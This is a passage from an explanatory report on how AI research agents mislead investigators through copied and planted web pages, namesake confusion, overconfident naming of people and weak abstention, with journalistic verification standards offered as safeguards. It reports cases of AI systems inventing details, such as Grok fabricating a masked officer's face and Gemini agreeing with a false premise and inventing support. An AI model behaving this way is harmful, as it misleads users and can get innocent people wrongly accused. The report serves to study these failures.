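| Call the numbers in four countries | All dead | No, without a phone |
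| Read the page's source code | A leftover message about adding a feature "in your next prompt" | Only if its browser returns the code |
| Look up the web address's registration | Created in 2026 through Hostinger, which sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month | Yes |
| Email the press contact | The messages bounced | No, without an email account |

An agent would probably have searched for the company and perhaps for its chief executive. It could also have checked the phone numbers and the registration of the web address, but it probably wouldn't have, because those details don't help answer a question such as "What does this company do?" and are useful only to someone who already doubts the website. The reporters doubted the website because it contradicted weeks of their own work, but an agent that started from the company's name would have seen the website first.

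A search of the company register could even have made the agent more confident, because Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals is a registered company. But the registration shows only that somebody set up a company with that name, not that the company has oil tanks in Rotterdam.

Google told ProPublica that its Overviews are reliable for the vast majority of searches, but that few good pages may exist for uncommon terms like these. Anyone investigating a shell company faces the same shortage. Hostinger took the website down after the reporters contacted it. A lawyer for the refinery startup said that the startup had no connection with the website and that the site had used its office address without permission. Nobody has established who made the site or why. An agent that believed the site would have reported that the executive had a global oil business, and might have accused the executive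 of hiding it.

### Machine-written news and planted pages

The Brownsville website was one page that search tools repeated. Machine-written news sites can spread a claim across dozens of pages, under different names and in different words.

*The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists* (Global Investigative Journalism Network, November 2026) gives the example of a company run by three brothers that bought dozens of real news publications and filled them with thousands of articles under more than 50 author names. The news site Futurism found that many of the authors had invented credentials and that some stories contradicted themselves in ways typical of unedited AI text. The company deleted dozens of profiles and articles and admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people". It then kept publishing AI-written stories, some under a general editorial byline.

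Agents have trouble recognising newspapers that a company has bought, because each has its own web address and often years of genuine reporting. If an agent counts outlets or trusts established names, it will mistake one company's output for agreement between several newspapers. GIJN adds that some newsrooms also publish machine-written stories because they edit poorly or a fake writer has deceived them, so such a story can spread to outlets that had no part in making it.

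The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 15,000 French sites that publish machine-written news. Jordaan (2026) reports in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* that fewer than 300 operators run most of them. Many of the articles translate or paraphrase real journalism to rank well in Google's news feed and AI search. These copies add no evidence even when the original story is accurate, and when it is wrong they make the error look well established.

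Paraphrases can be more persuasive than exact copies. Metales and colleagues showed four models false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented outlets. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims with one report and 90% with three identical copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% with three identical copies and 100% with three differently worded reports. With a note that the three copies came from one source, Gemini accepted none of the false claims. But it also rejected every true claim that carried the same note, so it treated the note as a warning instead of counting the copies as one report.

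Planting a page can take very little work. ProPublica reports that a BBC reporter published an invented article ranking himself as the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs, and that Google's AI and ChatGPT soon repeated it. Political actors have more serious reasons to plant claims. In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* reported that chatbots were citing material from an outlet under European sanctions. Neither report measures how often planted pages change a research agent's conclusion.

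### When more searching helps

In the experiment by Onweller and colleagues, citation support fell as agents made more tool calls. It seems reasonable to expect more searching to make findings more reliable, since it gives an agent more chances to find the truth and notice mistakes, but many of the additional pages may be copies.

In the Tarn Quay example, 20 more articles based on the local news story would leave the probability at 9%. One independent record of the same strength, such as a loan agreement that the developer signed as owner, would raise it to 50%. A filing that is ten times as likely to exist if the developer is not in control as if he is would instead lower it from 9% to 1%. More searching makes a finding more reliable if it reaches new original sources, including ones that could prove the agent wrong. It also helps when the answer is hard to find but easy to check, like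 the video game in the BrowseComp example, because the agent can discard its wrong guesses.

Agents don't necessarily search this way. When Jiao and colleagues gave agents a simulated search tool, the agents never used their planning steps to retrieve the weak page that the other pages had taken the claim from.

Searching more can also defeat a filter that removes copies. Metales and colleagues found that a text-matching program recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints. If an agent requires two separate sources, a single missed reprint can count as the second. The chance that the program misses at least one is 22% with three reprints (1 − 0.92³), 57% with ten and 92% with thirty.

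### Defences and their limits

**Tracing a claim to its earliest source** would expose the problem with the four articles about Tarn Quay. The agent can follow links and quotations, compare publication dates and look for shared phrases. But articles often omit their sources, websites change dates, and the earliest page online may repeat something said in a phone call that left no record. Pictures and videos can also be hard to trace. GIJN's *Investigating Disinformation in the Age of AI* describes how people reused old videos of unrelated explosions as evidence of attacks during the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Users who asked chatbots to verify the same video got contradictory answers.

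Even when an agent traces a claim correctly, it may lose the result before it writes the report. Jiao and colleagues found that GPT-4o recognised 97 of 100 weak origins when asked directly. When it had to answer from its own summary, without the pages, it called the claim established in 76 cases. Attaching its verdict to the summary as a separate label reduced this to 3 cases. But the label helps only if it is right. In another experiment, models given a wrong label called the claim established in 159 of 164 cases.

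Training can also help. Zhao and colleagues rewarded a small model during training for handling its sources well, but not for correct answers. The share of its answers that passed the check for independent sources rose from 31% to 62%. The model worked with a fixed set of pages, so it learned to use evidence better but not to search for it. If every page in the set came from the same original source, no honest answer could pass the check.

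**Grouping sources by origin** means showing the model one report from each group of copies. The text-matching program detected none of the 600 articles that three AI models had paraphrased. Metales and colleagues therefore built a second test, which measures how many of a report's names, numbers and quotations are missing from an earlier report on the same subject. It detected 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it detected only 17% of articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add details.

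The team tried both tests on 15,084 real articles with inserted claims. The share of lies that phi4 accepted fell from 57–67% to 9% for copies and 14% for rewrites, but phi4 still accepted 34% when the rewriter had added invented details. Neither test helps if two outlets agree to publish the same lie in separate articles. An investigator might detect this by finding out who owns and funds the outlets, as speakers in GIJN's guide recommend for disinformation campaigns in general.

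**Preferring official records** avoids most copied news, but an official-looking address doesn't make a page an official record. PPC Land's *Fake earnings stories persist on Google Finance despite two 2026 spam updates* describes stories about US company earnings that appeared on a web domain reserved for government use. Genuine records can also come from the same source. If the same lawyer filled in Tarn Quay's register entry, its tax form and the bank's ownership questionnaire, the three will agree even if the lawyer lied. To corroborate them, the compliance officer needs a document from someone who had another way of knowing who controlled Tarn Quay, such as the lender that approved the warehouse loan.

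## Confidence, abstention and the risk of naming the wrong person

Suppose the compliance officer obtains the lender's file on the warehouse loan, and it includes the name of the person who gave Tarn Quay's instructions. The officer still has to find out which person of that name the file refers to, and whether the evidence is strong enough to put the name in the bank's records. An error in the warehouse's price would make the report less useful, but somebody could lose a bank account or a job if the officer records the wrong name, and that person probably doesn't know that anyone is investigating.

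### Namesakes and merged records

If four adults in the country share the developer's name and a court record identifies a person only by that name, the chance that it refers to the developer is about one in four before considering other evidence. An agent that ignores this may attribute a namesake's bankruptcy to the developer, and the claim would still pass a citation check.

If the agent keeps going, it produces a merged record, a single profile that mixes facts about two people. The profile can look more incriminating than either person's real record, for example if it combines the developer's business at the port with a namesake's conviction for smuggling. Google's AI Overview apparently made this kind of mistake when it falsely described the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender.

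In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the decisive error in 1,243 failed runs by eight open models. In 141 (11.3%), the agent had found a relevant fact but attached it to the wrong target. This category includes confusing namesakes and moving a fact from one person to another, but also errors about dates and roles. In another 27.2%, the agent mishandled its candidates, for example by settling on one that matched only the most obvious clues. The study covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents make these mistakes overall.

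When models get a name wrong, they often choose a real person who is mentioned nearby in the material. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compared a model's names for speakers at public meetings with a research assistant's. In 86% of the conflicts, the name the model chose appeared elsewhere in the transcript, so the model had mostly attributed one real speaker's words to another.

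Asking a second model doesn't reliably catch the error. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), two models judged whether similar entries in a publication database belonged to the same researcher. They agreed with high confidence on seven pairs, but one pair was two different people who shared a surname, an initial and many co-authors. Seven pairs are too few to give an error rate, but the shared co-authors clearly misled both models.

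Agents can handle namesakes more carefully. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), an agent that checked 100 matched names mostly gave no verdict when several people or places shared the name. Most of its few errors were also namesakes, for which it should have given no verdict. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that collects an expert's public work, searches for the name first and, if it could refer to more than one person, asks the user to choose. If no user is present, the tool stops. An agent investigating Tarn Quay could likewise refuse to combine two records unless they share something besides the name, such as a date of birth or a company number.

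### An invented face and a false name

On 7 January 2026, a masked officer of the US immigration agency ICE shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. Users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to "unmask" the officer in images from a bystander's video, and Grok made up the part of the face hidden by the mask. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that such enhancement can produce a clear picture that is useless for identifying anyone (*AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, 2026).

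An unmasked image spread that evening with a false name. Nobody has established where the name came from, and neither NPR nor the fact-checking site PolitiFact attributes it to Grok. By the next morning, people were directing their anger at a Missouri gun shop owner and the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, who both had that name but had nothing to do with the shooting.

According to Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, the gun-shop owner had never been to Minnesota but resembled the man in the invented pictures. Anyone who looked up the name could have taken the resemblance as confirmation. By the time PolitiFact published its correction on 8 January, Meta had removed the owner's personal Facebook account and rejected his appeal.

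The false name might have drawn attacks even without the image, so it is hard to say how much of this harm the image caused. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1334* therefore records only that the image "purportedly" triggered the harassment.

A similar image had misled a police agency four months earlier. After the activist Charlie Kirk was killed in Utah in September 2025, the FBI released pictures of a person of interest, and users asked Grok to sharpen them. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* reports that Grok produced an image of a different person and changed the design on the man's shirt. A Utah sheriff's office shared one of these images as a "much clearer image of the suspect", although it carried Grok's watermark. The office later edited the post to say that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced. After police arrested a suspect, people compared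 his photograph with the altered images and argued that he was the wrong man.

Grok was editing pictures in both cases, but a research agent does something similar when it fills a gap in the ownership of Tarn Quay with a plausible name. Its users may also mistake the added detail for evidence.

A wrong identification does more harm when the authorities act on it. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes an innocent man whose arrest cost him $45,000.

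### When to name someone

A simple calculation shows how sure an investigator should be before naming someone. Let *p* be the probability that the name is right, *B* the benefit of naming the right person and *C* the cost of naming a wrong one. If naming nobody counts as zero, the expected value of naming is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is positive when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that the investigator should name the person only if

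*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If naming the wrong person does 19 times as much harm as naming the right one does good, the threshold is 19/20, or 95%. The table shows how the threshold changes for different uses, based on invented ratios of harm to good.

| Use of the name | *C* divided by *B* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A private list of leads that a person will check | 0.25 | 20% |
| A warning to the bank's own investigators | 4 | 80% |
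| Closing a customer's account | 19 | 95% |
| Publication | 99 | 99% |

An agent can't apply the right confidence threshold without information about how its answer will be used. A name that is good enough for a list of leads becomes dangerous when somebody copies it into a letter closing an account. *I-CALM* (2026) tries to give models this information by stating the payoffs for answering and abstaining along with the question.

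The investigator can also check the name before deciding, for example by paying for a certified record. Suppose the check always reveals the truth and costs *K*. Checking is better than staying silent if *pB* exceeds *K*, and better than naming the person immediately if (1 − *p*)*C* exceeds *K*. With *B* = 1, *C* = 19 and *K* = 0.2, checking is best when *p* is between 20% and about 99%. Real checks are less certain, but when a mistake does this much harm, even an investigator who is 97% sure should usually make one more inquiry.

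### Who decides what a mistake costs

In practice, the person who uses or publishes the name sets *C*, but someone else bears most of the harm from a mistake. A website gains readers by naming a developer, who loses customers if the name is wrong. If the developer's loss is 19 times the benefit of a correct name, but the website expects to bear only a tenth of that loss through lawsuits and lost trust, its own *C* is 1.9. This lowers its confidence threshold from 95% to 66%, so the website could follow the formula and still publish many names that it shouldn't.

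Someone without a stake in publication could instead put a value on the harm of naming the wrong person. A court does this afterwards when it awards damages, and an editor or a bank's compliance department can do it in advance. Whoever does it should count the accused person's full loss, including any part that never reaches court because the person can't afford to sue.

A deeper objection is that the formula adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. Even with the right *C*, an investigator who names 1,000 people, each with exactly 95% confidence, will wrongly name about 50, none of whom agreed to the risk or will share in the benefit. The usual defence is that every system for finding wrongdoers makes some mistakes, and that naming nobody also harms people, such as the victims of a money launderer. This is a good argument for accepting some risk, but weaker for an agent that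 costs a few dollars a run than for a police force. When investigations are cheap, people run more of them and on weaker grounds, so the number of wrongly named people can grow even if the threshold stays the same.

Evidence that isn't about the person can also satisfy the formula. If 96 of the 100 companies registered at one address were fronts for fraud, a 95% threshold would allow the bank to accuse the owner of any of them, including the four honest ones. Most people would find that unfair, so it makes sense to require some evidence about the particular person as well as a high probability.

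### How rare the right answer is

The threshold applies to the real probability that an identification is correct, which can be much lower than an agent's test results suggest. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had an agent try to identify 338 users of an internet forum after removing their names and other direct identifiers. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on 86 (the published counts total 337, not 338). Its precision was 90% (226 of 251).

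All 338 users had linked their forum account to a public professional profile, so every search had a right answer. Many real targets have left too little on the public web for anyone to identify them. The share of targets that an agent could find is the *base rate*. The table shows how it affects precision if the agent still names 67% of the findable targets correctly and names the wrong person for 7.4% of all targets (25 out of 338).

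| Share of targets that can be found | Right names per 10,000 targets | Wrong names per 10,000 targets | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,686 | 740 | 90% |
| 50% | 3,343 | 740 | 82% |
| 10% | 669 | 740 | 47% |
| 1% | 67 | 740 | 8% |

As with the solved and unsolved companies, precision falls with the base rate even though the agent behaves the same way. At a base rate of 10%, a name the agent gives is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. At 1%, about 11 of every 12 names are wrong.

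Even the 90% in the first row is below the 95% threshold. A user with that threshold would have to discard the less certain names, which requires a confidence score that distinguishes correct names from wrong ones.

### Does the error rate stay constant?

The constant rate of 7.4% is an assumption, though Lermen and colleagues argue for something similar. They expect their test to overstate how many real people an agent can identify, but see no reason why a well-calibrated agent should guess wrongly more often on ordinary profiles than on those in the test. Such an agent should abstain when it finds nobody who fits.

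The same team's smaller experiments give mixed evidence. The agent named the wrong person for 5 of 25 academics on Reddit (20%), 1 of 36 people discussing their careers (3%) and 2 of 33 interviewed scientists (6%). The researchers had to judge the scientist matches themselves because they didn't know the true identities. With samples this small, chance could explain part of the spread. The career group supports the argument for a low error rate, since the posts contained few identifying details and the agent abstained on 26 of the 36. But the first two groups also consisted of people whose identities were known, so they don't show what the agent does when there is no correct match.

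Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested that situation, though with questions about general knowledge instead of people. They ran 557 questions twice, once with a full index of Wikipedia and once after removing every passage that contained the answer. With the answer missing, Claude Opus 5.5 abstained on only 0.4% of one set of questions and 2% of the other. It answered about half the questions wrong and most of the rest correctly from memory.

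Opus 5.5 and Search-R1, a small model trained to search, also gave wrong answers more often when the answers were missing from the index. With the full index, Opus 5.5 was right on 54% and 58% of the questions in the two sets, so it was wrong on at most 46% and 42%. Without the answers, it was wrong on 53% and 50%, an increase of at least 7 and 8 percentage points. Search-R1's error rate rose by at least 33 and 37 points, because it almost never abstained and gave wrong answers to questions it had previously got right. An agent investigating a private person might do worse than Opus 5.5, since it would have no memory of the answer.

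The next table keeps the results for findable targets the same but varies the assumption about how often the agent names somebody when the target can't be found.

| Wrong namings when the target can't be found | Precision if 10% can be found | Precision if 1% can be found |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 39% |
| 7.4%, as in the main experiment | 47% | 8% |
| 20%, as with the Reddit academics | 26% | 3% |
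| 74%, if the agent names someone as often as before | 9% | 0.9% |

Precision is low in all of these cases. If one target in ten can be found, an agent that names the wrong person for only one in a hundred unfindable targets still has a precision below 90%.

Lermen and colleagues report a much more impressive result for another system, which matches Reddit profiles within a fixed pool. They calculate that if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, the system could still find 9% of the matches at 90% precision. In a million profiles, that would be nine right names and one wrong one. But they tested only about 5,000 profiles without a match, too few to measure an error rate of one in a million. Even if the system made no mistakes on those 5,000, its true error rate could be as high as 0.06%. At that rate, it would give about 600 wrong names along with the nine right ones, a precision of 1.5%.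 The researchers note that their estimates vary a lot when matches are this rare.

### Getting agents to abstain

Stronger models don't necessarily abstain more. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of questions that combine text and images, supports an earlier finding that a model's size has almost no effect on abstention and that training it to reason makes abstention worse.

Instructions help to some extent. When Chandradevan and colleagues told Opus 5.5 to answer "unknown" unless the search results contained evidence, it abstained on about 20% of the questions with missing answers. Three other models responded much better when the search tool reported that it had found nothing reliable, abstaining 84% of the time on average, up from 24%. But the researchers had programmed the tool with information about which answers were missing. A tool without this information detected far fewer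 of them, and nobody has it in a search for the owner of Tarn Quay.

Official-looking material can make abstention less likely. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models to predict short-term price movements, which are close to coin flips, and let them decline. The models made a prediction in 6.5% of cases when they saw only the question and in 54% when they also saw a professional panel of market indicators. In a related experiment, a panel of invented numbers had about the same effect as a real one. Seeing a panel made the models answer more often but barely changed their stated probabilities, most of which stayed close to 50%. The effect varied widely between models, and four of the 12 never made a prediction, with or without a panel.

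Predicting prices is very different from investigating people, but the study supports recording whether an agent names someone, because its stated confidence may not reveal that it is about to do so. Evaluators should also include cases that have an answer. Otherwise, as Aggarwal points out, a model that always declines gets a perfect score.

### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation of an agent that names people should report the number of wrong names per hundred cases, the precision at each level of stated confidence, and how often the agent abstains when there is no answer to find. The table shows hypothetical results for 100 companies whose owner can be identified from the record and 100 whose owner can't.

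| Agent's stated confidence | Right name | Wrong name, owner identifiable | Wrong name, owner not identifiable | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 38 | 0 | 2 | 95% |
| High | 20 | 4 | 9 | 61% |
| Medium or low | 7 | 6 | 14 | 26% |
| **All names** | **65** | **10** | **25** | **65%** |

The agent gave 35 wrong names in 200 cases, or 17.5 per hundred, and abstained on 75 of the 100 companies whose owner nobody could identify. If the bank uses only the names with very high confidence, it gets one wrong name per hundred cases but misses 62 of the 100 identifiable owners.

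The bank has to measure the accuracy of these confidence levels separately for each model. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested re-identification and found that one model's names were right 97% of the time at "very high" confidence but only 44% at "high", while the two levels were much closer for several other models. Confidence also varies between runs. When Wen and Li repeated their search on 72 real interviews for which an agent had named somebody with high confidence, only 42 of the names held up.

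The bank also has to adjust the results in the table for its own mix of cases. Suppose only 100 of its next 1,000 companies have an identifiable owner. At the rates in the test, the names given with very high confidence would include 38 right and 18 wrong, a precision of 68% instead of 95%. Precision could be even lower, because two wrong names in 100 cases are compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. At that rate there would be 63 wrong names, and precision would be 38%.

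## Journalistic verification standards applied to agents

When few companies have an identifiable owner, even the names an agent gives with very high confidence can be wrong more often than right, so someone has to check each name before acting on it. Journalists and human rights investigators have long had the same problem, because they make claims about named people without an answer key. They rely on procedural rules, each of which guards against a particular kind of mistake.

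### Five standards and the mistakes they catch

In its voluntary 2014 code of ethics, the US Society of Professional Journalists tells journalists to verify information before releasing it and to use original sources whenever possible. Verifying first prevents errors of haste. A column in The Hill, *Whoa, there! Journalism's new code of ethics*, gives the example of false news reports that the congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords had died. Going to the original source prevents errors made when one writer summarises another, such as leaving out the paragraph in which the developer sells Tarn Quay.

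Members of the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) approved a revised code in October 2026 with 93% of the vote. According to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026), the changes cover machine-generated content, verification and fairness in reporting allegations. The draft never used the term "AI", which would have dated it, and didn't ban AI from research or writing, but it made journalists responsible for their work whatever tools they use. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who advised the drafting committee, told CJR in *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) that some journalists might choose to have AI write up material they had gathered, but would have to take responsibility for the result. By this standard, an editor who publishes an agent's mistake, such as the wrong owner's name, is responsible for it.

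The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* sets standards for online research into war crimes and human rights violations. The UN Human Rights Office (OHCHR) developed it with the law school of the University of California, Berkeley. Fortuna (2025), in *Berkeley Protocol*, lists six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. Preservation comes before verification because a page may disappear before investigators can verify it.

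Investigators who follow the Protocol also document the *chain of custody*, a record of who has held a piece of evidence and what they did with it. This record helps others authenticate the evidence later. OHCHR warns that information can't count as reliable for establishing facts if investigators collected or preserved it by unsound methods. For example, a genuine post may be useless as evidence if the only copy is a cropped screenshot without a date or web address.

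Many newsrooms also apply a *two-source rule*, under which they don't publish a serious claim until two independent sources have confirmed it. The rule protects against a single source who is lying, mistaken or repeating gossip, but how well it protects depends on the strength of the sources. In the earlier example, the claim about the developer started at odds of 1 to 99, and two independent sources of moderate strength raised its probability only to 50%. Reaching 99%, the example's threshold for publication, requires a combined likelihood ratio of 99 × 99, or 9,801. Two equally strong sources would each have to be 99 times as likely to name the developer if the claim is true as if it is false. Sources like the local news site had a ratio of 10, so four independent ones would be needed.

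Two sources can be enough for reporters because they are selective about which sources they count. Testimony from a former accountant who paid Tarn Quay's bills on the developer's orders is much better evidence than a news article. An agent that counts any two web pages follows the wording of the two-source rule without judging how good each source is.

Some magazines go further and have a separate fact-checker go through the article line by line. The checker marks every statement of fact and compares it with a document, a recording or the person who supplied it. This catches small changes in meaning between the notes and the finished text, for example when "a company linked to the developer" becomes "the developer's company". Unlike a citation check, it also covers sentences without a citation and what the sentences imply together. An article could accurately report that the developer met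 the professional director in May and that Tarn Quay bought the warehouse in June, and still wrongly suggest that they planned the purchase at the meeting.

The fifth standard is the *right of reply*. SPJ tells journalists to diligently seek out the subjects of their coverage so that they can respond to allegations of wrongdoing. A subject may have information that no search could find, such as an unpublished contract of sale or proof that the court record is about someone else with the same name. Newspapers have their own versions of the rule. The Guardian expanded its section on the right of reply when it revised its editorial code for the first time since 2011, as MediaPost reported in *'The Guardian' Updates Its Editorial Code*.

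### Taking the Tarn Quay report through the steps

Suppose the agent's report names the developer, and the compliance officer wants to check it to a journalist's standard. The table shows how much of each step an agent could do.

| Step | Who can do it | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | Agent | Decide what the agent must save |
| Trace each claim | Agent assists | Ask people for documents and first-hand accounts |
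| Grade the sources | Agent assists | Judge motives and approve the grades |
| Seek contrary evidence | Agent assists | Think of other explanations and decide when to stop |
| Put the allegation to the person named | Accountable person, with a draft from the agent | Make contact and assess the reply |
| Decide whether to name the person | Accountable person | Make the decision and answer for it |

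The news site may rewrite its article after a call from the developer's lawyer, and the company register may overwrite an old entry, so the agent should save every page as the site sent it, with the address and the time. It should also compute a *hash*, a short code derived from the file that changes if even one character changes. If the developer later disputes what the article contained, the officer can use the hash to show that nobody has changed the copy since the agent saved it.

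An agent can do this for every page it opens, including those it doesn't cite, which few people would have the patience for. A reviewer could then discover that the agent had read about the sale and left it out. A hash doesn't show that an article is true, or even that the agent saved one. The saved file may contain only a robot check or an error message, as many of Zhang's downloads did. A program should check the file for these while the original page is still online.

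The next step is to list the report's claims and trace each one to its origin. The agent can make the list and establish that three of the four articles copied the local news site. If the local article doesn't explain how its reporter learned of the developer's role, the officer has to ask the reporter, who may have seen a contract or heard a rumour at the port. The reporter's source may talk only to someone who can credibly promise to protect them.

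In *AI Applications in Investigative Journalism* (2026), a review of 44 studies, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) concludes that AI systems can't verify new information that investigators uncover until it exists in digital form. Such information often decides an investigation, because people who hide something usually try to keep it off the web.

The officer then has to grade the sources. Intelligence analysts often use the Admiralty code, which grades a source's reliability from A to F and the credibility of each piece of information from 1 to 6. Separate grades are useful for Tarn Quay, where the company register is an excellent source for who filed as a director but poor evidence of who controls the money. The lender's file may be better evidence of control, because the lender stood to lose the loan if it dealt with the wrong person. An agent can suggest grades based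 on a source's track record and position, but a person should approve them, since a grade may depend on something the agent doesn't know, such as the accountant's lawsuit against the developer.

Seeking contrary evidence means looking for evidence that the developer is *not* in control. The wording of the request matters here. In the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions* (OSINT is open-source intelligence), staff of the human rights organisation WITNESS describe testing chatbots on pictures. Google's Gemini correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when they asked a neutral question. But when they said they had read that it showed the Los Angeles fires and asked for confirmation, Gemini agreed and invented supporting details.

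In another test, they altered a photograph of a shopping centre in Iraq that had burned down in July 2025, making the building look intact and adding a date in October. Gemini treated the date as plausible. It mentioned the fire only when they asked whether the picture showed the building's current condition. These examples from 2025 don't establish error rates, and newer models may do better. They suggest the officer should ask direct questions such as "Has the developer sold Tarn Quay?" and "Who else could have given the lender instructions?", and should have a second agent argue that somebody else is in control.

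The WITNESS staff also point out that open-source investigators expect anyone who repeats their steps to get the same result, while a chatbot's answer can change with the wording or the date. A second agent's opinion that the report is correct therefore shouldn't count as a verification step. If the second agent finds a document that the first missed, the officer can use that document, because anyone can open and read it.

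Before recording the developer as the owner, the officer would ideally put the allegation to the developer. The agent can draft the letter and check that it includes every serious claim in the report. A person has to send it, because the developer needs to know who is making the accusation and whom to answer. That person also has to judge whether the letter would expose a confidential source. A denial the developer gave a newspaper two years ago is no substitute, because the developer hadn't seen the new evidence. The earlier example rubric gave three points for including that denial, so an agent could earn full marks for fairness without anyone contacting the developer.

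A reply also needs checking. Guilty people deny accusations too, so a bare denial changes little, but a dated contract of sale could overturn the whole report. Sometimes the investigator can't ask for a reply. In many countries, for example, a bank that has reported a customer for suspected money laundering must not let the customer find out. The bank loses the check most likely to reveal an innocent explanation, so it should keep recording the developer's role as a suspicion.

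Last, an editor decides whether to publish, or in the bank's case a senior compliance manager decides whether to act. The decision depends on more than whether the claim is true. SPJ reminds journalists that legal access to information doesn't by itself justify publishing it, and that private people have a greater right than public figures to control information about themselves. It also asks them to consider the consequences of identifying a suspect before any charges. An agent could list these considerations, but it can't lose its job, apologise to the developer or explain the decision to a court. The editor should preferably have had no part in the investigation and have no reason to want it to succeed.

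### BBC Eye's agents

A team at BBC Eye, the BBC World Service's investigations unit, divided the work between agents and people in much this way when investigating nationalist vigilante groups in Russia. The reporters had interviewed more than a dozen people, including current and former members of the largest group, Russkaya Obshina, and had seen financial documents. To understand the scale of the movement, they built a system called Haystack, which they describe in the Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system*.

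The reporters chose more than ten nationalist groups. One agent collected 10,000 of the groups' social media posts, and others made 55,000 assessments of the text and images, looking for signs such as nationalist ideology, raids on migrants and violence against minorities. Another agent turned reporters' questions, such as how many posts mentioned raids on work sites, into database queries. A supervising agent assigned the tasks and asked the reporter about unclear instructions.

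The team considered letting agents collect, assess and analyse posts in response to a single complex request. They decided against it because the models guessed less and strayed less often when a reporter gave instructions at every stage, including which posts to assess and how many. Reporters also got more precise leads after they replaced an answer scale from "definitely" to "definitely not" with "yes", "no" and "not sure".

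People checked the system's output while developing it and could read the model's reasons for each assessment in a database. Once they trusted it, they let it process more posts. It found hundreds of leads that they might have overlooked, and team members verified these by reviewing the evidence themselves. The agents also flagged euphemisms for migrant workers, such as "visiting specialist", and reporters who didn't speak Russian checked the terms with colleagues who did.

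The team has published no error rate, which makes the system's counts hard to judge, because checking leads doesn't verify a count. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 posts describe a raid, and the agent correctly labels 90% of those and 95% of the rest. It would report 925 posts about raids, 475 of them false alarms. Reviewers who read all 925 would remove the false alarms, leaving 450. They still wouldn't know about the 50 posts the agent missed, because they would have no reason to open them.

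If one group used more euphemisms than the others, the agent might miss more of its posts, which would distort a comparison between groups. The BBC team made such a comparison cautiously, writing that Russkaya Obshina "appeared to have" the most prolific presence on the ground. A newsroom can estimate how many posts the agent missed by having someone who speaks the language label a random sample of the rejected posts. In the example, about one rejected post in 180 describes a raid, so a useful estimate would require a sample of well over a thousand posts.

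### Newsrooms where the checks failed

Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, keeps a record of newsroom mistakes involving AI. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, reports that the New York Times presented an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as a quotation from him. A reader who knew his views might not have noticed anything odd. A line-by-line check would have caught the mistake, because it requires comparing the quotation with a recording or transcript.

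Other newsrooms failed to check that the writer was real. The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column under the name of an author who didn't exist, and its staff noticed nothing suspicious until the supposed author sent an invoice under a different name. A year earlier, Wired had also missed the signs of a fake freelance journalist in the text and discovered the deception through a payment record.

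A policy doesn't guarantee that people follow it. The Australian news site Crikey had strict rules on AI, but a writer used ChatGPT while editing a series of articles, which Crikey then took down. The Sydney Morning Herald removed an article after its author, an academic, admitted using AI to write it.

These cases don't give an error rate because nobody knows how many articles the same newsrooms checked successfully. Tobitt also notes that editors sometimes catch fake journalists before publication. Several of the cases concern undisclosed AI writing rather than false claims. Still, the cases do show that experienced editors can approve machine-written text without noticing anything wrong, even at publications with strong standards and a reputation to lose.

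### Does human review make agents' errors harmless?

Having a person review every report is a reasonable safeguard against a research agent's mistakes if the reviewer finds almost all of the errors and takes less time than doing the investigation would have. Both conditions are doubtful, though people often defend research agents on the grounds that a reviewer will correct their mistakes before readers see the report.

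Reviewers get tired, and most of what they check is correct. In a report with 40 claims and two errors, a reviewer finds nothing wrong 38 times. After a week of such reports, the reviewer might naturally read the links less carefully. The newsroom cases don't show how quickly attention fades, so an organisation would have to measure it among its own staff.

Fluent writing makes an agent's errors harder to notice. When a human reporter is unsure, the draft often has a vague sentence or a missing name, but an agent can state an invented majority stake as confidently as a well-sourced date. The Guardian warns in its code, as quoted by MediaPost, that generative AI introduces errors "in unpredictable ways", so a reviewer can't simply learn where to look. The citations may not help either. In the experiment by Onweller and colleagues, most of the cited pages opened and covered the right topic,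 even when they didn't support the claim.

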